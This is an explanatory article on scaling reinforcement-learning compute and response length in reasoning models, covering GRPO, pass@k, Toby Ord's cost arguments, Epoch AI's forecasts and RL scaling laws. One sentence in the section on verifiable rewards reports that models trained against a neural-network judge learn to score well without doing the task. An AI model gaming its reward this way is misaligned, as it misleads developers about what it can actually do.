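# Scaling reinforcement-learning compute and response length in reasoning models

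## What happens when a reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and each update makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, brought the approach to wide attention. Developers have since used far more computation for this training and let models write far more text per question, because accuracy tends to rise with both. Responses also tend to get longer during training, even when the reward does not depend on length, and researchers disagree about why.

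### From predicting text to checking answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. One hundred tokens are about 75 English words, according to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 10,000-token response is about 7,500 words.

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This makes it good at continuing a text, but not at following instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers teach it to follow instructions with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates curated examples of good responses. The model then usually goes through RL, in which it learns from its own attempts.

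The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. It predates RL for reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt was enough to make ordinary models write intermediate steps and to raise their accuracy on hard problems. Writing the steps down helps because each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can use partial results it has already written.

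RL needs a score for each attempt. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply this score, which is called a verifiable reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, they ran the code against test cases. They avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning problems because they found that, in large-scale RL, the model learns to score well with such a judge without doing the task. The mathematics checker in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Guo and colleagues also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between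 the right tags, but their rule-based reward does not depend on the reasoning's content or length.

### One training step

Guo and colleagues took one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, straight from pretraining to RL. One step of its training went like this:

1. Draw 32 questions from the training set.
2. Have the model write 16 responses to each, 512 in all. Each complete response is a rollout. The model picks every token at random according to its probabilities, so the 16 differ.
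3. Check each answer and record the reward.
4. Compare each rollout's reward with the rewards of its group, the 16 rollouts for the same question. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

The next step starts from the adjusted model, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. (In practice DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and cut them into 16 batches, one per step, so the rollouts came from a slightly older version of the model than the one under training.)

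The algorithm behind the last two steps is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's average reward instead. Training maximises

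$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_G}{G}\right],$$

where $\ell_i$, the contribution of rollout $i$, is an average over its tokens:

$$\ell_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big\}$$

with

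$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model itself (the "policy"), which assigns a probability to each possible next token.
- $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the rollouts.
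- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions $q$ from the training set and over the rollouts for them.
- $G$ is the number of rollouts per question, $o_i$ the $i$-th rollout, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ its $t$-th token and $o_{i,<t}$ everything before that token.
- $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\hat A_i$ its advantage: reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
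- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability when the model wrote it.
- $\mathrm{clip}$ holds that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developer sets.
- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting.

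Clipping limits how much the objective can improve from changing a token's probability on a single batch. If a token had probability 0.10 in a successful rollout and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If the rollout failed, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.08.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a response contains a mistake but later corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. GRPO relies on a large number of rollouts to offset this, since useful steps should appear more often in the successful ones.

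Few recent recipes use the formula unchanged. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the drift penalty. The Olmo team also leaves it out, and replaced the division by $|o_i|$ because that division can bias training with respect to response length.

### A group of four

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes four rollouts, ending in 408, 408, 398 and 418. The first two are right, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two correct rollouts get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the two wrong ones get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The update therefore gives equal weight to making the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

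Other results give a lopsided push:

| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The rewards therefore don't raise or lower any token's probability, whether the model has mastered the question or doesn't know how to start. If the recipe includes a drift penalty, it still changes the weights, but it contains no information about which answers were right. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large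 Language Models*, call such a group degenerate and point out that it still uses its full generation budget.

Degenerate groups are common when groups are small. If a model solves a question 90% of the time, all four rollouts in a group of four will be correct about 66% of the time. With 16 rollouts, the chance that all are correct falls to about 19%, but the model has to generate four times as many. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as needing far more samples per question than older methods, because a rollout's advantage is measured only against the other rollouts in its group. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question, while the GRPO runs in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) used 8.

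Choosing better questions also helps. Before training its 7-billion-parameter model, the Olmo team had the model try each question eight times and removed questions it solved more than 62.5% of the time. During training, the team discarded degenerate groups, in which every answer earned the same reward, and kept sampling until the batch was full. The method in *sGPO* (2026) uses a similar low-compute trial pass to set the group size for each question as well.

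The table also shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives the odd one out a larger advantage when the group is closer to unanimous. A single success in a group of 16 gets +3.87. The Olmo team considers this an unwanted bias towards questions that are too easy or too hard, so it subtracts the mean without dividing.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model solves in one attempt. Because attempts vary, researchers average over several. For example, Khatri and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 1,000 questions held out of training, and repeated this every 100 training steps.

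Pass@k is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The two can lie far apart. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested an early OpenAI programming model that solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. To estimate pass@k they drew *n* samples per problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged over problems the quantity

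$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

in which the fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* are all wrong. For the group of four above, with *k* = 2, there are six possible pairs and only one consists of two wrong answers, so the estimate is 5/6, or 83%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75%, is biased. It comes out too low on average.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if only someone with an answer key could tell which one. Chen and colleagues had a version of their model write 100 programs per problem. At least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems, but the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability passed on 44.5%. A rise in pass@1 after RL may therefore mean that the model solves new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally.

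### Two kinds of compute

RL compute is the computation that developers spend on this training. Test-time compute is what the finished model spends on each question afterwards.

Researchers measure RL compute in at least four units. GPU-hours count the hours for which graphics processors run, and Khatri and colleagues' largest run took 100,000 of them. The unit depends on the chip, so an hour in one study may buy more than an hour in another. Arithmetic operations are free of that problem but leave out the time that chips sit idle. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count rollouts:

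$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ the number of rollouts per problem and $M$ the number of update steps. They prefer rollouts to tokens because nobody can tell in advance how many tokens the model will write. Steps alone are the loosest unit, since a step meant 512 rollouts for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 768 for Khatri and colleagues.

The rollout formula gives 32 × 16 × 10,400, or about 5.3 million, rollouts for R1-Zero's training. Khatri and colleagues report that the training used 100,000 GPU-hours. That is an average of about 53 rollouts per GPU-hour, over a run in which responses grew much longer.

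The usual unit of test-time compute is the number of reasoning tokens per question. OpenAI bills these tokens as output even though they do not appear in the visible answer, so the count converts directly into money. Other units are operations and seconds. When a user draws several answers and keeps one, the number of samples also counts.

### Why longer responses make training dearer

A model generates rollouts in training the same way it answers questions afterward. If its responses double in length, each answer costs users about twice as much, and each training step has twice as much text to generate. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the mean response of a 32-billion-parameter model grew from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 in 320 steps. For a batch of 512 rollouts, that growth increases the text generated per step from half a million tokens to five million.

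Generating responses also takes up most of the training time. With responses capped at 16,000 tokens, He and colleagues found that generation took 84% of training time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model. With caps of 32,000 or more, the share passed 95%. Generation is slow because the model must write tokens one at a time, each requiring a full pass through the network, whereas the update can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. In the simplest set-ups, the update also can't start until the longest response in the batch is finished.

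The Olmo team overlapped generation with updating, but generation was still the bottleneck. A typical step took 1,000 seconds, and the update needed only 125 of them. Rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens in one measurement. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took a smaller share of the time, 49% on a workload with shorter, production-style responses and 58% on a version with long chains of thought.

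If generation takes 90% of a step and its time grows in proportion to response length, doubling the length makes the step 1.9 times as long (0.1 + 2 × 0.9). If generation takes 49%, the step becomes about 1.5 times as long. Both estimates are low, because the update also has more text to process. Plotting accuracy against steps can therefore make training look more efficient than plotting it against GPU-hours, since later steps, with their longer responses, take more GPU time.

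### Reading a logarithmic axis

Plots of accuracy against compute, including OpenAI's for o1, usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis. Equal distances on this axis represent equal ratios, so 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours are as far apart as 10,000 and 100,000. The midpoint between 1,000 and 10,000 is about 3,160, whereas on a linear axis it would be 5,500.

Suppose a model scores 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 10,000 and 60% after 100,000. The three points form a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, but the returns are diminishing, because the first ten-point gain takes 9,000 extra GPU-hours and the second takes 90,000. On an ordinary axis, the same data would climb steeply and then flatten. At ten points per tenfold increase in compute, accuracy would reach 100% at a billion GPU-hours, so the logarithmic trend can't continue beyond that.

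## What did OpenAI's o1 plots show, and how far has RL compute grown since?

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it published two scatter plots in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Both show the model's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, against compute on a logarithmic axis. The left plot varies training compute, and the right plot varies the compute used to answer. In both, the points lie close to a rising straight line. OpenAI wrote in the caption that performance "smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute".

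OpenAI also reported scores on the 2024 exams. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the problems, or 1.8 out of 15. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Both gains came from using test-time compute for extra attempts. The right-hand panel reports pass@1, so its extra compute presumably went into longer chains of thought, although OpenAI did not explain how it varied the amount of compute.

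### What OpenAI left out

Neither compute axis has units or absolute numbers, so an outsider can't tell whether the compute for the first dot in the left panel cost thousands of dollars or millions. OpenAI credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but did not name it or describe the training problems or the reward. A later version of the figure has relative numbers. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reproduces that version in his November 2025 paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, and reads a range of about a hundredfold on both axes.

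"Train-time compute" in OpenAI's o1 plots probably means RL compute alone, without pretraining. OpenAI wrote that o1 improves "with more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reached the same conclusion in 2025 from an extended plot that OpenAI showed at the launch of o1's successor, o3. In that plot, the earliest version of o1 has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores around 25% on the AIME. A language model with so little total compute would almost certainly do very badly on the exam, which even leading models found difficult until late 2024. If the axis included pretraining, OpenAI would also have had to train a series of o1 models with most of their pretraining missing. Much more likely, the points start from a fully pretrained model and only the amount of RL varies.

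### What a straight line costs

Ord had set out the implications for cost in January 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means

$$\text{accuracy}=a+s\,\log_{10}C,$$

where $C$ is compute, $s$ is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase, and $a$ is a constant. To gain $\Delta$ more points, someone has to multiply the compute by $10^{\Delta/s}$. If $s$ is 30, ten points take 2.2 times the compute and 60 points take a hundred times as much.

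Compute requirements that multiply like this are typical of brute force, and Ord asked whether o1 was doing any better. He compared it with *Large Language Monkeys*. That 2024 paper ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best solution. Its results also form nearly straight lines on a logarithmic axis between success rates of about 20% and 80%, so the shape of OpenAI's plot doesn't show whether o1 was reasoning skilfully or guessing repeatedly. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force. The vertical axis gives some support for that, because OpenAI plotted pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, rather than for the best of many.

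Plots of this kind can also overstate a new model's improvement. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, OpenAI's best published score rose from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 within months. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than a thousand times as much test-time compute as the low-compute version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person will do the same task for about $3. The two models' curves covered separate ranges of compute, so nobody could compare the models at equal compute. OpenAI had also tuned that version of o3 on the benchmark. Ord would have been more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau than by a line shifted to the left, which only divides the cost by a constant.

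### RL compute against thinking time

In his November paper, Ord compared the slopes of the two panels. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, but the same increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. In the extended plot from the o3 launch, which uses another version of the AIME, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The last column below gives the increase in compute needed to go from 20% to 80%, found by extending each straight line.

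| Curve | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, test-time compute | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100× |
| o1, RL compute | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 4,300× |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 7,400× |

Ord treats the RL slope as half the test-time slope, which gives his round figure of 10,000. Because accuracy can't pass 100%, he assumes the lines are the middle parts of S-shaped curves. Logistic curves through the same end points give about 11,000× for the o1 panel and 4,500× for the longer plot. The figure is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three even if he read every dot correctly, but that is too little to close the gap between thousands and a hundred.

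Ord finds nearly the same test-time slope as o1's for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another AIME benchmark, and for several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. He notes that for other combinations of model and benchmark, performance levels off early or climbs more slowly.

By Ord's rule, ten times the RL compute should improve accuracy as much as about three times the thinking tokens, since half an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.2. OpenAI's charts of accuracy against tokens fit this, as o3, which had ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on a software benchmark and a science benchmark, which Ord takes as a sign that it had ten times o3's RL compute. He has no separate figure for GPT-5's training, so this comparison can't also test the rule.

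The effects of RL and thinking time are also hard to separate, because much of RL's effect is to make long chains of thought useful. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, the model it was probably trained from. At equal length, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better, and most of its gain came from chains about 30 times longer. He estimates that RL added around 1% to the training cost of such early reasoning models, but the longer chains needed for its full benefit made each answer 30 times as expensive.

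Ord then tried to compare RL with pretraining, which takes a longer argument. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one of them from experiments with board games, suggest that matching such a step with test-time compute takes about 1,000 times more of it. Doubling the number of orders of magnitude, from three to six, gives a factor of a million for RL. Ord calls this an educated guess, and each part of the argument could be well off.

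What a developer pays for extra RL depends on how much it was doing already. If RL compute is a fraction $r$ of pretraining compute, ten times more RL multiplies the total training cost by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}.$$

At $r=0.01$ the factor is 1.09, so the gain requires little extra compute. When RL compute equals pretraining compute, the factor is 5.5, and beyond that it approaches ten. Ord concluded that one or two more jumps requiring little extra compute might remain, after which most of the gains from this method would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

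Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agreeing that RL gains come largely with longer outputs and that thinking longer is often the cheaper way to solve a task the model can already manage. But it advised taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord had read slopes off a few points on plots whose axes had no absolute numbers, and the slope depends on the recipe. Epoch pointed to a study of RL scaling in which one recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much lower compute than o1's. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the company's spending. If better problems and algorithms have since doubled the slope, the 10,000-fold requirement falls to 100-fold.

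Epoch also doubted that long answers would stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take between three years and a little over four. Epoch warned that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them. Ord's concern was the high initial price of new capabilities, which remains even as older capabilities get cheaper.

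### How much the model learns from a rollout

Ord makes a second argument, about information, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction at every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most information a token could provide. A trained model can already predict most of that information from context, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

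In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns one thing at the end of a rollout. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the outcome conveys on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, 0.47 bits when it is 0.9 and 0.08 when it is 0.99. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for the o1 generation, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about a thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure. For long software tasks, where a rollout may run to a million tokens, it gets at most a millionth of a bit.

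Ord cautioned that both figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit would supply more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since information about success is always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a careless forum comment matters little. He guessed that RL teaches narrow skills deeply, and that the shortage of information would lead to weaker improvement on everything the developer did not train for.

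*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay whose author at first shared Ord's view, builds on the last of those caveats. RL often produces large gains in a few hundred steps, and sometimes visible ones in ten, which would be very strange if the number of bits were what mattered. The essay argues that pretraining spreads its many bits over every feature of the text, whereas the few bits from RL all concern success at the task. The best evidence for this is that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful rollouts works less well than RL, according to the essay, even though it gets a training signal from every token, as pretraining does. The essay accepts that bits are scarce and concludes that RL can move a model only a short distance. This would explain why RL needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, and why the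 gains stay close to the tasks that developers train on, a point on which Ord agrees.

The shortage of bits does not by itself explain the shallow slope of the o1 training panel. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, the accuracy equation would become

$$a+s\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000}=(a-4s)+s\log_{10}C.$$

The line moves to the right and its slope stays the same. A shallower slope requires learning to become less efficient as training goes on, which longer responses could cause. Suppose response length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as it roughly did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, its slope against compute is half its slope against steps.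 This could explain much of the shallow slope, but OpenAI has not published the o1 response lengths needed to confirm it.

### From R1-Zero to Grok 4

Ord's warning about cost depends on how large RL had become beside pretraining. Developers have disclosed this only in fragments, and in different units.

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ operations | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
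| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, about 10²³ operations | under 1% | Nvidia's GPU-hours, converted by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ operations | about 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| o3 (OpenAI) | about 10 times o1's | undisclosed | OpenAI's launch chart |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | undisclosed | about 100% | xAI's launch chart, as Ord reads it |

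The two DeepSeek rows look inconsistent. R1 went through more stages of training than R1-Zero, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's figure assumes that the RL generated about 2 trillion tokens. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, which would total 170 billion tokens even if every one had reached 32,000. At the same number of operations per token, that comes to about 5 × 10²² operations, less than 2% of what pretraining took. For R1-Zero, at least, the 3.75% from Khatri and colleagues is much more believable. The share in GPU-hours would naturally be higher than the share in operations, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text one token at a time.

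Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra score well for the little RL they had, but their developers had first fine-tuned them on worked solutions, many written by stronger reasoning models. Their compute totals don't include the training of those stronger models, so the totals are a poor guide to how much compute o1 or o3 required.

OpenAI has disclosed only the ratio between o1's and o3's compute. Its launch chart shows the final o3 with ten times o1's compute, and o3 followed o1 by about four months. Epoch AI inferred a rough upper limit on RL compute from an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in January 2025. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the RL stage was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch calculates that hundreds of millions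 would buy more than 10²⁶ operations, so RL runs at the start of 2025 were probably well below that. The amounts in the essay may have been illustrative, and Amodei could only guess at what other companies were spending.

xAI went furthest in public. Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, came out in July 2025 after training on 200,000 GPUs. The launch video included a chart of compute for successive Grok models, in which Ord reads RL as about level with pretraining. In November 2025 he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were close. He estimated that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold since the method's beginnings, while total training cost had at most doubled.

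### Epoch's forecast and what followed

Before Grok 4 appeared, Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would reach the level of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning "may slow down" too. The largest runs then used a little over 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times DeepSeek-R1's estimated 6 × 10²³. Tenfold growth every three to five months would close that gap in seven to eleven months.

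Epoch also warned that suitable problems might run short, that training on mathematics and code might not carry over to vaguer tasks, and that the experiments needed to find a good recipe might cost far more than the final run. But it allowed that progress might continue surprisingly well after compute growth slowed, if most of the gains so far had come from better data and algorithms.

Grok 4's launch chart showed RL compute matching pretraining compute early, within months of the forecast. However, a launch chart from one company is weak evidence about the industry.

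The growth rate is harder to check because most developers keep their compute totals secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company launched that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the same limit appears in an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Anthropic has clarified that the limit includes RL compute.

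If RL compute had started from Epoch's figure for R1 in mid-2025 and grown tenfold every five months, the slow end of the range, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, or 2 × 10²⁶ starting from the lower estimate for R1-Zero. Both figures exceed the limit on most Claude models for *all* their training, so RL compute for those models can't have stayed on the steep path. Epoch had expected such a slowdown. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Anthropic also didn't divide the total between pretraining and RL, so RL could be a tenth of it or more than half.

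Progress in model capabilities has not visibly slowed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the shift to reasoning models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported continued fast improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms, and expected that progress could speed up further, even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the algorithmic research. Epoch had allowed for this possibility in 2025. Algorithmic progress also weakens the more pessimistic reading of Ord's slopes, because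 his arithmetic holds for a fixed training recipe and the recipes have kept changing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published newer curves, but these concern pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, going back to GPT-3.5. Two weeks later Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan stressed that the measure does not depend on the RL stage, so it can't show how much RL either company does or how much that RL improves its models.

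### The curves from Meta and Microsoft

Two other companies did publish RL curves in 2026. Meta released Muse Spark, a model that works with images as well as text, in April. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) plots pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems and reports "log-linear growth" in both, meaning a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The rise in pass@16 is more interesting, because if the model had only become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, pass@1 would have risen towards a flat pass@16. Some of that rise might be memorisation of the training problems, so Meta also plotted accuracy on tasks the model had not seen in training, and it rises smoothly there too.

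Meta measured compute only in steps, and the compute per step will have varied with the length of Muse Spark's responses. Under a penalty on thinking time, its responses on the AIME and some other tests first grew, then shrank sharply, then grew again. A plot against GPU-hours or operations could therefore have a different shape, and converting steps into either requires the batch size and the response lengths. When Meta updated the model in August, it said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).

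Microsoft disclosed more about its recipe. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model with a trillion parameters, about 35 billion of them active for each token. RL started from a base model that had not been trained on reasoning traces. During a long run on science, mathematics and code, accuracy rose on AIME 2025 and on a hard set of programming problems. In a second run, on software engineering, it rose on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. Microsoft describes these gains as log-linear over many thousands of steps. The finished model scores 97.0% on AIME 2025.

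These steps are much larger than R1-Zero's. Microsoft samples 128 rollouts for each problem that passes a first screening, and a training batch can hold up to 12,000 sequences, compared with 512 rollouts for R1-Zero. The compute per step also changed during training, because the team first capped responses at 8,000 tokens and then repeatedly doubled the cap to 128,000. A step near the end could therefore involve up to 16 times as much text as one near the beginning, though average response length will have grown less than the cap. A length penalty also limited responses until the team dropped it at the final cap. If average length grew in proportion to the number of steps, the line would be half as steep against compute as it is against steps.

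The science and mathematics curve also joins several runs. When training collapsed, or when a better base model became available, Microsoft collected about a million successful reasoning traces from the RL so far, fine-tuned a base model on them, and resumed RL from there. The plot marks these restarts and colours the segments by base model. Microsoft also improved its algorithms and infrastructure during the climb. Some of the rise in accuracy therefore comes from better pretraining and methods rather than more RL, and the curve alone doesn't show how much.

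## Can the gains from more RL compute be predicted?

The straight-line plots from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft describe training that had already happened. A developer deciding whether to pay for ten times more compute needs a formula that fits the early part of a run and correctly predicts the score after much more compute. Pretraining has had such formulas for years. Khatri and colleagues made the first large attempt at one for RL in October 2025, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

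### A curve with a ceiling

They describe the pass rate $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours of RL with a sigmoid, or S-shaped, law:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. $A-R_0$ is therefore the most that RL can add.
- $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain.
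- $B$ sets the steepness. Going from 10% of the gain to 90% takes 81 times the compute if $B$ is 1, and 9 times if $B$ is 2.

The law applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of training questions. Changing any of these can change its parameters.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with $B$ = 1 and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ = 4,000 GPU-hours. At 4,000 GPU-hours it has made half of its possible gain and scores 0.45. At 16,000 it has made 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, of the gain and scores 0.54. At 64,000 it has made 16/17 of the gain and scores about 0.58. A straight line through the scores at 4,000 and 16,000, plotted on a logarithmic compute axis, rises by 0.09 for each fourfold increase in compute. At 64,000 it reaches 0.63, which is above the ceiling.

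| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 64,000 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 256,000 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two curves agree exactly in the first three rows, and between those rows they never differ by more than about half a percentage point. Khatri and colleagues compute each score from 16,000 sampled answers, and random sampling alone gives such a score a standard error of up to 0.4 points. A researcher could therefore increase compute sixteenfold and still be unable to tell which law the model was following.

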